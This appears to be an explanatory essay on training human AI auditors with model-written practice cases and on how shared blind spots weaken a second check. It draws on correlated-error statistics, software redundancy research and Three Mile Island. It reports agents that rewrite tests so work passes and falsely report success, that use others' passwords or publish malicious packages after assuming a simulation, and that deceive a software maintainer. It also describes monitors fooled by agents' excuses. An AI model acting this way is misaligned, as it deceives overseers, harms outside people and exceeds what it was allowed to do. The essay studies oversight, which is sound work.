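# Training Human Auditors on AI-Generated Practice Scenarios: Whether the Model's Blind Spots Are Passed On

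## What auditors practise on and what a blind spot is

An AI auditor is a person who examines an AI system's behaviour or output for faults. Like pilots and radiologists, auditors get better by working through practice cases. AI models can now write those cases cheaply, act out the behaviour in them and grade the answers. But if a model overlooks certain kinds of failure, auditors trained by it may overlook them too, and the human check would then miss the same failures as the model's own check.

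A hypothetical trainee in her second week reads a transcript, the step-by-step record of what an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools) did when a company asked it to fix a bug in its payment software. The agent could not find the bug, so it rewrote the test that had exposed it and reported the job done. She marks the transcript "misbehaved". The model that wrote the transcript also grades her answer, and it marks her correct. In the next transcript, the agent finds someone else's password, writes that this is surely a simulation, and logs in. She marks this one "misbehaved" too, but the model grades her answer as wrong, on the grounds that the agent had good reason to think nothing was real. She notes the correction and moves on to the next case.

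### Who audits AI systems

Much of the auditing happens inside the companies that build the models. Expert red teams attack a model before release to find its weaknesses, and some companies also recruit ordinary users, who notice failures that experts overlook (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026, *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*). Governments have their own testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Outside evaluators such as the research organisation METR examine models and company reports under contract.

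A much larger group works in ordinary firms. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) analyses hiring systems in which software reads applications, scores them and draws up a shortlist, and human resources staff make the final decision. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues write in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that the EU's AI Act requires organisations using such high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These reviewers usually work while the system is running, whereas an auditor at a laboratory may read a transcript weeks later. Both have to look at what a system did and decide whether something is wrong.

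Demand for AI auditors is rising fast. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. California passed laws in September that set up a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for an accreditation programme with tiered certificates. Even experienced auditors have to keep learning, because AI systems change faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

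### Why real cases are scarce

Auditors have few real transcripts of AI systems going wrong to practise on. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched about 481 million transcripts after discovering that its models had broken into outside computer systems during security tests. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for a closer reading. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and nothing else as severe, or about one incident per 120 million transcripts. That rate covers only one kind of failure, and because Claude did the closer reading, the search could have missed anything Claude does not recognise.

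Other searches have also found little. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) aimed to develop software that spots violations in transcripts, but found few clear violations in the natural ones and had to manufacture some. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues at AISI, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research and confirmed no instance of it.

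Some test conditions make failures common. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a difficult hacking exercise that AISI gave agents in July 2026, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. One agent invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. An institute could collect practice material this way, but doing so would put strangers at risk.

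Confidentiality also limits what is available. Brundage and colleagues argue that many details that bear on safety are legitimately secret, and companies control what is released. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though that assessment concerned the speed of research, not failures. Companies do not always redact so much. Anthropic redacted nothing from the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), although it had the right to. But these reviewers worked from the company's written report alone. Raw transcripts are released less often, and Anthropic chose to publish the transcript of one of its four incidents.

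Even a published transcript is useful as a test only until the trainee learns the answer, because after that it can't show whether she would have found the problem herself. Anthropic's transcript came out with a long analysis of what the model did wrong, so it no longer works as a test for anyone who has read the news coverage, but it can still serve as a worked example.

### The parts of a practice scenario

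A practice scenario has four parts: a situation, some behaviour within it, an answer key and feedback. In the trainee's first case, the situation is the faulty payment software and the agent's orders, and the behaviour is everything the agent then does. The answer key is the verdict "misbehaved", and the feedback is the explanation she gets after answering. Either a person or a model can supply each part.

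An instructor can write a paragraph describing the situation from experience or ask a model for fifty. There are more ways to produce the behaviour. The instructor can run a real agent in an environment with a built-in temptation, use a model that researchers have trained to have a hidden fault, or have a model write the whole transcript as fiction. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with hidden faults for *AuditBench*, a collection made for auditing games, in which the player hunts for a planted fault. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) used 500 fictional transcripts in which agents sabotage research or copy out their own weights (the numbers that make up a model). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the transcripts, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether they looked realistic, and each one was revised until it passed.

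That realism check relies on a model to decide what is plausible. In the transcript that Anthropic published, the agent spends some 260 steps searching for a phone number, and briefly for money, so that it can register an email account. A model used to judge realism a year earlier might well have rejected that as implausible.

The instructions given to the writing model often supply the answer key. If the model was told to "make the agent cheat", the transcript is labelled "cheated". Labels made this way can be very consistent. In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 wrote examples of a model's reasoning, and the built-in labels agreed with a separate judge on 1,284 of 1,287. Such agreement shows that the writing model followed its instructions, but not that the instructions drew the line between good and bad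 conduct in the right place. "Clean" transcripts carry a further risk, because the label means only that nobody asked for a fault, and the writing model may have included one without detecting it.

Feedback may be the most influential part of the practice, because it can state a rule. A trainee who is told only that her answer is wrong learns about one case, but if the model adds that an agent may do as it likes once it has concluded that it is in a simulation, she can apply that rule to every transcript she reads afterwards.

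It also matters which model writes the practice scenarios. This model, the generator, can be the audited model itself, the one the trainee will later have to check. Whatever causes that model to make an error may then also keep it from writing the error into a practice case or labelling it as an error. The generator can instead be a related model, from the same developer and with much of the same training, as when one Claude model writes cases for people who will check another. Or it can be unrelated, like the Claude model above, whose examples were used to study Qwen, a model from a different company. Even unrelated models are trained on much of the same public text. A case can also involve more than one of these relationships. An auditor of Claude who practised on the 500 transcripts would be reading text that an unrelated model wrote and a related model selected because it looked real.

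### Blind spots, coverage and hit rates

A blind spot is a kind of failure that a model seldom recognises, reports or produces as an example. Anthropic found one when it tested whether its monitoring would have caught the worst of its four incidents. In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model got onto the internet and published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, while writing in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. One of the monitors, running on Claude Opus 4.8, flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions. When the researchers removed the model's written reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the same monitor flagged about half.

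So the monitor could recognise the behaviour, but not when it also saw the agent's excuse. Similarly, separate copies of Mythos 5 that looked at each piece of evidence by itself judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems, but during the run the model clearly drew that conclusion in about 1 per cent of its steps. A model can therefore have the relevant knowledge and still have a blind spot. Other Anthropic monitors, designed to stop agents from leaving their test environment, did catch the behaviour reliably. A single incident is not enough to tell whether another company's monitor would have done any better than Opus 4.8.

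The trainee's password case has the same flaw in its answer key. To see how such a flaw affects her auditing, suppose she later audits 100 real transcripts, 20 with a failure and 80 clean. The numbers are invented, and the last row shows the kind of failure that falls in the generator's blind spot.

| Kind of failure | Real cases | In the practice set? | Caught before practice | Caught after practice |
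|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites a test so that it passes | 10 | Yes | 5 | 9 |
| Reports work it did not do | 6 | Yes | 3 | 4 |
| Oversteps its task, assuming a simulation | 4 | No | 2 | 2 |

Her hit rate, the share of real failures she catches, rises from 10 in 20 to 15 in 20, or 75 per cent. A hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of clean transcripts she wrongly flags, because someone who flags everything has a perfect hit rate. If she flags 8 of the 80 clean transcripts, her false-alarm rate is 10 per cent. Coverage is the share of real failures whose kind appears in the practice set, which here is 16 of 20, or 80 per cent.

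Fidelity is how closely simulated behaviour matches real behaviour in the respects that matter for the task, such as length. Mythos 5 settled on its plan within the first 70 of nearly 1,900 actions and published the package around action 1,400. Reading a record of that length is a different task from reading a two-page transcript with the fault in the middle. Transfer is the use of a practised skill on cases outside the practice set. A trainee who learned to spot rewritten tests in payment software, and then notices an agent quietly loosening a hospital's safety checklist, has shown transfer.

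The table shows a blind spot passed on by omission. The practice set never contained an agent that oversteps because it assumes it is in a simulation, so the trainee got neither better nor worse at catching one. She used to miss 10 failures, 2 of them of this kind. She now misses 5, still including 2 of this kind, so its share of her misses has doubled. The model would miss these failures too, so they are the most likely to get past both checks. An exam written by the same generator would leave them out and give her a score of 13 out of 16.

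If the password case is put back with its wrong verdict, she learns something false from it and stops flagging such agents. She catches 13 of the 20 failures, still more than when she started, but the 7 she misses now include all 4 of the kind she used to catch half the time. On the generator's exam, her answers on those 4 would be marked correct. Coverage rises to 100 per cent, because every kind of failure now appears in the practice set, including the one with the wrong label.

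An expert reading the answer keys can find a false lesson, such as the password case, and object to it, but will notice an omitted failure only by comparing the scenarios with a list of failures from another source.

### The case for letting a model write the cases

The arguments for model-written practice scenarios are strong. Park and colleagues note that thorough red-teaming takes expertise, people and time that most organisations adopting AI do not have. A firm that cannot spare an expert to audit its hiring software is unlikely to spare one to write two hundred practice cases about it. Inventing harmful material also wears on the people who do it. A model can write that material instead, though trainees still have to read it.

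Repetition is perhaps the greater gain. A trainee who keeps missing rewritten tests can practise on thirty more that afternoon, each in different software and a little better hidden, and used cases can always be replaced. The practice also puts nobody outside the room at risk, because a fictional version of AISI's incident has no real maintainer for an agent to deceive. But producing more transcripts cannot supply a kind of failure that the generator never writes.

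Real cases do not come with reliable answer keys. In July 2026 Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. After a fuller investigation, the company concluded that the models had reasoned with a bias and acted recklessly, and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. A trainee who had practised on the July verdict would have learned from people much the same false lesson as in the password case.

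Specialists leave gaps in coverage too. Before the incidents, Anthropic's staff had never tested a model on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its bounds. Model-written practice should be compared with what trainees would otherwise get, which for many would be a few published incidents and whatever their supervisor remembers.

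## How shared errors weaken a second check

An auditor's hit rate does not show how much she adds to a check that a model has already made. If the model reliably catches rewritten tests, a trainee who becomes excellent at spotting them will mostly catch failures the model has already caught. The failures that get through are the joint misses, which both the model and the auditor overlook. Their number depends on how often each misses something and on whether they miss the same things.

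### The joint-miss formula

Suppose failures fall into different kinds. For failures of kind x, let m(x) be the chance that the model's own check misses one and h(x) the chance that the auditor does. Suppose also that the misses are independent within each kind, so among rewritten tests, for example, the auditor is no more likely to miss the ones the model missed than the ones it caught. The chance that both miss a failure of kind x is then m(x) times h(x). The rate at which both miss across all failures is the average of this product over the kinds, weighted by each kind's share of failures, and is written E[mh].

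A tempting shortcut is to multiply the two overall miss rates, E[m] and E[h]. A model that misses 22 per cent of failures and an auditor who misses 18 per cent would then let about 4 per cent through between them. But the shortcut leaves out a term:

E[mh] = E[m]E[h] + Cov(m, h)

Cov(m, h) is the covariance of the two miss rates. For each kind of failure, we subtract the model's average miss rate from its miss rate on that kind, do the same for the auditor, and multiply the two differences. The covariance is the average of these products over all failures. Expanding the product gives E[mh] − E[m]E[h], which is the formula rearranged. The covariance is positive if the auditor tends to be weak where the model is weak, negative if she tends to be strong there, and zero if her miss rate is the same for every kind of failure.

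In an invented example, 80 per cent of failures are of familiar kinds and 20 per cent fall in the model's blind spot. The same model wrote the auditor's practice scenarios.

| | Share of failures | Model misses | Untrained auditor misses | After practice, blind spot left out | After practice, blind spot taught wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar failures | 80% | 5% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Blind-spot failures | 20% | 90% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
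| All failures | 100% | 22% | 40% | 16% | 18% |
| Joint misses predicted by the shortcut | | | 8.8% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Actual joint misses | | | 8.8% | 7.6% | 9.4% |

The untrained auditor misses 40 per cent of each kind of failure, so the covariance is zero and multiplying the two average miss rates gives the correct joint rate. In the last column, practice has cut her misses on familiar failures to 10 per cent, but false lessons like the password case have raised her misses in the blind spot to 50 per cent. Her overall hit rate rises from 60 to 82 per cent, yet joint misses also rise, from 8.8 to 9.4 per cent. Out of 1,000 failures, 94 now get past both checks, 90 of them in the blind spot. Multiplying the two average miss rates would have given about 40.

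If the practice set leaves out the blind spot, her misses there stay at 40 per cent and joint misses fall to 7.6 per cent. The omission limits the gain but causes no harm by itself. Even if she never missed a familiar failure, joint misses would fall only to 7.2 per cent, because the model was already catching nearly all of those. A course that taught her nothing about familiar failures but cut her blind-spot misses from 40 to 30 per cent would reduce joint misses further, to 7.0 per cent, although her overall hit rate would rise only from 60 to 62 per cent.

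Here the practice does net harm once auditors miss more than about 47 per cent of blind-spot failures, so a rise of about seven points in that miss rate cancels the benefit of the practice. If blind-spot failures made up 5 per cent of all failures instead of 20, the same flawed practice would reduce joint misses from 3.7 to 2.7 per cent. With these miss rates, the practice does net harm only when more than about one failure in seven falls in the blind spot. An organisation that relies on the model to find its failures has no easy way of knowing that share.

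### When the auditor sees the model's verdict first

The formula assumes that, within each kind of failure, the auditor's chance of a miss does not depend on what the model did. That assumption may fail if she sees the model's verdict before reaching her own. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, examined this problem in breast-cancer screening, where software marks suspicious features on an X-ray and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient. A reader who sees the X-ray and the marks together may give less attention to areas the software left unmarked. Studying the X-ray alone before looking at the marks can keep the two searches separate.

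Their illustration uses invented but realistic figures. The software misses 41 per cent of the difficult cancers. The reader fails to recall 40 per cent of patients whose cancer the software has marked and 90 per cent of those whose cancer it has missed, or 60.5 per cent overall. Both therefore fail on 37 per cent of the difficult cancers (41 per cent times 90 per cent), compared with 25 per cent if their failures were independent. For an auditor in this position, h(x) has to be her miss rate on the cases that the model has missed, which may be much higher than her usual rate.

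The illustration also shows that improving the software helps more on difficult cancers than on easy ones. Easy cancers make up nine cases in ten, but making the software ten times less likely to miss them lowers the share of patients wrongly sent home only from 18.9 to 18.7 per cent, because readers find these cancers nearly as well without the software's mark. The same improvement on the difficult tenth of cases lowers the share to 17.1 per cent.

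Staff who review a shortlist drawn up by software work under the same conditions. In the extreme case, an auditor who reads only the transcripts that a monitor has flagged will miss everything the monitor missed, however skilled or well trained she is.

### Programs that failed together

The formula comes from N-version programming, a software engineering method used for some safety-critical systems. Separate teams write the same program, and all the versions run at once with a vote on the result. The method is appealing because two programs that each fail once in a thousand runs will fail together once in a million if their failures are independent.

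Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more random cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked 28th program.

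Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 cases in which two or more failed.

Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared among students at both universities, so a shared classroom alone does not explain them.

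Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misstating what it had involved. The original claim covered only one application and concerned whether versions fail independently, not whether extra versions help. Extra versions do help, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that when Knight and Leveson grouped the versions into threes and let the majority decide, the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. Some groups of three were still considerably worse than some single programs.

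Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why programs written separately still tend to fail on the same inputs. Some inputs are harder than others. Let d(x) be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on input x. Two programmers who never communicate will both fail on that input with probability d(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this comes to E[d]² + Var(d), where Var(d) is the variance in difficulty across inputs. If failures were independent, the average would be only E[d]², so the two programs fail together more often than independence would predict, unless every input is equally hard. When one program fails, the input was probably a difficult one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

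Shared errors can make two checks far more likely to fail together. In a made-up example in the 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues, a single program fails on 0.58 per cent of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on about 0.003 per cent of inputs, but in the example they both fail on 0.37 per cent, roughly a hundred times higher.

Eckhardt and Lee's result is the joint-miss formula with the same miss rates for both checks, which describes an auditor who has acquired all of the model's weaknesses. In the invented example above, she would catch 78 per cent of failures, up from 60 per cent without training. But 16.4 per cent of failures would get past both checks, nearly twice as many as before training.

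A second check helps more if it uses a different method from the first. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) gives each team its own difficulty function, so what is hard for one team may be easy for the other. The variance in difficulty is then replaced by the covariance between the two functions, which can be negative. Two checks with deliberately different methods could therefore fail together less often than independent ones.

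The 2001 review notes that a second method may fail on quite different inputs from the first and still be so unreliable that using the first method twice would be safer. The review also found no way, at the time, to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, so the covariance has to be measured.

### Errors that language models share

Language models from different companies tend to share errors, as do separately written versions of one program. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, with 349 models on HuggingFace and 71 on Helm. When both models in a pair got a question wrong on Helm, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On HuggingFace the figures were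 42 and 13 per cent.

Generating practice scenarios with a model from a different developer than the audited model's may remove only a small part of the overlap in the two models' errors. After controlling for accuracy and other characteristics, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on their errors more often than two from different companies, but only by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. Accurate models shared more errors than weak ones, even across companies.

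These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They can't be used directly in the joint-miss formula, which needs the rate at which both are wrong. They matter most where one model grades another, because a judge that shares a mistake will mark it as correct. In the same study, judge models overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

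A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues comes closer to showing a joint miss. Up to 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants purely at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. With language models, the figure was around 20 per cent. Part of that gap is appropriate, because a poor match for the job should rank low at every firm. But if one firm's model wrongly rejects an applicant, the other 19 firms can't be relied on to correct the error.

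Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions even if their errors are unrelated, so high agreement alone does not show that they share errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure called CAPA that corrects for this. It takes the agreement between two models, subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, and divides by the largest value that difference could have. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than chance would predict, and higher scores mean their mistakes are more similar.

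Goel and colleagues then had nine judge models mark other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, including models from other families, and the effect remained after the researchers controlled for the models' actual accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated a small Qwen model 71 per cent correct and a larger Llama model 67 per cent, although the small model scored 41 per cent and the Llama 51 per cent on the multiple-choice version of the test. The researchers also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. Both 2025 studies used models that are now far behind the best, so the size of the overlap may have changed, but neither gives reason to expect it has shrunk.

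### Whether a different model makes a better checker

Even so, a checker from another model family can help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 documents and pieces of code and ran 900 review sessions. A strong reviewer from a different model did not score significantly better than the original model in a fresh session, but the two found partly different errors. Of the errors that at least one of them found, both found 41 per cent. One review by each model caught 56.7 per cent of the planted errors between them, compared with 42.7 per cent for two fresh sessions of the original model. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strong outside model, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than its difference from the original. A weaker outside model did no better than the original.

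*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) presents stronger evidence for mixing model families. The task was to pick the best of several candidate answers, mostly to mathematics and science questions. When the candidates came from DeepSeek-V3.2, selecting by agreement among models from other families worked better on all seven benchmarks than using a single model as the verifier. On four of them, it also beat selecting by agreement among DeepSeek's own repeated answers, so the advantage did not come from counting votes alone.

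The choice of checker still matters a lot. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), Wang, Lou and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B exam questions with a hint favouring one option, such as a remark that experts recommended it. A second model then read the question and Qwen's reasoning and answer, and gave the final answer. On the questions that cited experts, using GPT-4o as the checker raised accuracy from 66.5 to 82.8 per cent. On questions where the user stated a personal opinion, GPT-4o made no real difference, but Zhipu's GLM-5 raised accuracy from 65.5 to 89 per cent.

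Kimi-K2.5, from another Chinese company, Moonshot, was the worst checker on questions that included a claim about what most people had chosen, lowering accuracy from 83 to 40 per cent. This was unexpected, because when answering alone it was the model least swayed by such claims, and its responses differed most from those of the other models. Wang and colleagues used 200 questions for each figure and tested the outside checkers on only one model's answers, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. But a 43-point drop is far too large to be noise, and it shows that a model can resist these claims when answering alone, and respond differently from other models, yet still be a poor checker.

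Kimi also received Qwen's reasoning before it answered, so the two did not work independently. Similarly, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 monitor flagged far fewer of an agent's actions after reading the agent's excuses for them.

### What the model results leave open about people

These studies compare one model's errors with another's. None of them measured people's errors, either before or after training by a model. If two models share many errors, practice scenarios written by one may well mislabel failures that the other would also get wrong. A trainee may still not adopt the wrong label, because she may remember a counterexample from her own work, distrust the feedback or forget it. Exam questions also don't test which failures a model would include in a scenario.

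Goel and colleagues trained strong models on answers from weaker ones and found that the strong models gained more when the two differed more in their mistakes. The same may not hold for people learning from an AI generator, because training adjusts a model directly towards the answers it is given, whereas a person can reject them.

People may also share weaknesses with a model before any training. Knight and Leveson's students had no model to learn from, but they still made the same mistakes as one another because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. Long transcripts with a plausible excuse in them may be hard for people and models alike. A positive covariance after a course therefore doesn't prove inheritance unless it was lower beforehand, so estimates of overlap need test results from before and after the course.

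There is some direct evidence that training and method can lead people to miss different faults. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) uses an experiment on railway signalling software. After a common introduction, half the students learned to check code by reading it and half learned to test it by running it. Each student looked for eight planted faults in each of two programs, and the researchers used the results of 27 checkers and 36 testers. On the second program, 81 per cent of the checkers missed one particular fault, compared with 28 per cent of the testers. Another fault was missed by 94 per cent of the testers and 15 per cent of the checkers.

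The covariance on that program was negative, at −0.038. Multiplying the two average miss rates gives a prediction that one checker and one tester would both miss 21.7 per cent of the faults, but the figure calculated fault by fault is 17.9 per cent. Two checkers would both miss 25.3 per cent. On the first program the covariance was slightly positive, at 0.004, and a mixed pair still did better than two checkers, missing 19.9 per cent of the faults compared with 23.5 per cent.

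These are calculations from individual results, because nobody worked in pairs, and they cover only 16 faults. The students also did different jobs, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference came from their training. An organisation that gives its auditors different training but the same transcripts would probably see a smaller effect.

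## Failures the practice scenarios leave out

### Three Mile Island

In 1979 the operators of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, faced a combination of readings that their training simulator could not show. Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, also ran the simulator. If the company overlooked a way its reactors could fail, the operators might therefore never practice for it. An auditor who trains on AI-generated scenarios depends on the AI model in much the same way.

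The reactor heats water under such high pressure that the water does not boil. A tank called the pressuriser, which holds both water and steam, controls the pressure. When the water in the system expands, it rises in this tank and squeezes the steam, so the pressure rises too. When the system loses water, level and pressure usually fall together. Operators therefore took a high level to mean that the reactor had plenty of water.

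A leak at the top of the tank breaks that link. Steam escapes and the pressure falls, which makes the hot water around the fuel start to boil. The bubbles push water out of the reactor into the tank, so the tank's level rises even though the system as a whole is losing water.

The accident began at 4 a.m. on 28 March, when pumps failed and the reactor's water heated up. A relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened to let out steam, as it should, and then stuck open. A control-room light showed only that the valve had been signalled to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. After two minutes, emergency pumps started automatically and poured in about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) a minute. The operators saw the water level in the pressuriser climbing and feared that it would fill completely, which makes the pressure hard to control and which they had been trained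 to prevent. They shut down one pump, cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute and began draining water from the reactor. The valve had been open for 2 hours and 22 minutes before anyone closed the backup valve behind it. By then the damage had begun, and within half an hour as much as two-thirds of the core was above the water.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reported in *The Need for Change* (1979) that the simulator used to train operators could not combine a rising pressuriser level with falling coolant pressure, and that its sessions did not prepare them for several failures at once. Neither the government's training standard nor the licensing examinations had exposed this gap, since the training met the standard and Three Mile Island's candidates scored above the national average in the examinations.

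The supplier already knew that relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with its reactors, but it did not tell its customers or stress the problem in its courses. In 1977 operators at another plant, Davis-Besse, had cut off emergency cooling during a similar incident. One of the supplier's senior engineers warned that this mistake could cause a serious accident, and 13 months later it did. The training department wrote its courses on its own and had little contact with the plants' designers. Comparing the simulator's exercises with the company's incident records would have revealed the omission, but more hours on the same simulator would not have.

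Training was only one cause. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, the written procedures were confusing, and the operators dismissed other signs of a leak, such as a hot drain pipe. In *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*, Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980) found that a short operator standing at the front panels could not see 26 per cent of the displays on the vertical panels. They also found that simulator sessions took up only 5 per cent of training time, so even a perfect simulator might not have changed the outcome.

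The gap was not limited to one supplier. According to *Task I.A.4*, a review by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), simulators of the period were acceptable only close to normal operation and handled mixtures of steam and water poorly. The NRC's analysts later assumed that more realistic simulators would cut operator errors by 30 per cent, but they had no studies to go on and relied on engineering judgement.

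The accident also shows that an omission can do more harm than in the joint-miss example, where leaving out a kind of failure didn't change the auditor's miss rate on it. At Three Mile Island, ordinary practice had supported the rule that a high level means enough water, which was wrong in the one case the simulator left out. An auditor could similarly learn to trust agents that explain themselves openly if every cheating agent in her practice set also hides what it did. She would then be more likely to pass an agent that logs in with someone else's password and writes down why.

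### Why models return to the same cases

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text, and each new request with the same prompt draws on the same probabilities. Suppose a model asked for a transcript of a misbehaving agent writes about a rewritten test 80 per cent of the time, and about each of 20 other kinds of failure 1 per cent of the time. After 50 separate requests, about 12 of those 20 kinds will not have come up. After 500, nearly all of them will have, but about 400 of the transcripts will be about rewritten tests. Any kind of failure whose probability is practically zero will still be missing.

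Real models can be this lopsided. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 95 categories and, in a 96th task, to pick any word. Each model answered each prompt eight times. Oak made up 95 per cent of the answers for trees, and hammer 95 per cent of those for tools. In 28 of the 96 tasks, one answer made up at least 80 per cent of responses. When asked for any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time.

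When models did not give the most common answer, most gave the same alternative. For example, 91 per cent of the condiments they gave other than ketchup were mustard. Using several generators may therefore add less variety than it seems to. People also have favourites, but the models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that Parikh could compare. Word frequency in ordinary text did not explain the models' choices. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", yet it made up only 4 of the 828 vegetables they gave. A generator may likewise leave out a kind of failure that is common in practice.

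One-word answers show only a model's first choice, and an instructor would normally ask for longer ones. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) examined longer answers to 100 open-ended requests, with 50 answers from each model to each request. Each pair of answers was scored for similarity, with 1 meaning practically identical. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' answers was also high, ranging from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, Jiang and colleagues saw two main clusters, one around rivers and a smaller one around weavers.

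Some of that similarity comes from the measure. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that two answers to the same request typically score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, and that 20 to 32 per cent of such pairs score above 0.8. The pairs in the original study still passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the measure doesn't explain all of the similarity. Neither study had a reliable set of human answers for comparison, and those might also be similar, since people have compared time to a river since antiquity.

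Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the metaphor task with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of 750 answers, but there were also many rarer images, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. This is better for an instructor than two clusters would be, because the instructor can draw out the rarer ideas. However, much of this variety came from five models that offered several metaphors to choose from.

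Training on human preferences causes part of this loss of variety. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the people who rate models' answers tend to favour familiar text (typicality bias), and training then pushes the model towards such text. Research summarised in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) also traces the loss to this stage. But Parikh, using models whose developers had released intermediate versions, found that the largest loss came earlier, when the model learns to imitate example answers.

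The narrowing may start earlier still. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) presents evidence that models have these preferences before either kind of training, and that certain prompts bring them out. Switching to a less heavily trained generator may therefore help only partly. In Parikh's census, such models gave the most unusual answers, but without random sampling they mostly gave the common ones.

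None of these studies asked models to come up with failures. The nearest evidence comes from software testing, where a test is useful if it covers a case in which the program might go wrong. In *From What to How* (2026), a DeepSeek model wrote tests for a program in which an item could be confirmed, cancelled or pending. It tested the confirmed and cancelled states but consistently overlooked "pending". However, *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) compared tests on real bugs in Python programs and found that the models' tests ran almost the same share of the code as people's and scored higher on detecting faults. Models do not always leave out more than people do, and training written by people can also omit failures, as the course for the operators at Three Mile Island did.

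### Asking for less typical cases

The easiest remedy is to ask the model for something unusual. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the metaphor request, including one that told the model to consider what most language models would write and then choose something else. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the answers that could be classified. The effective number of ideas, a count that gives less weight to rare ones, rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but not by a statistically significant amount. The share of answers that could not be assigned to any one idea also roughly doubled. Asking for unusual cases can therefore make the most common kind less frequent without clearly adding new kinds.

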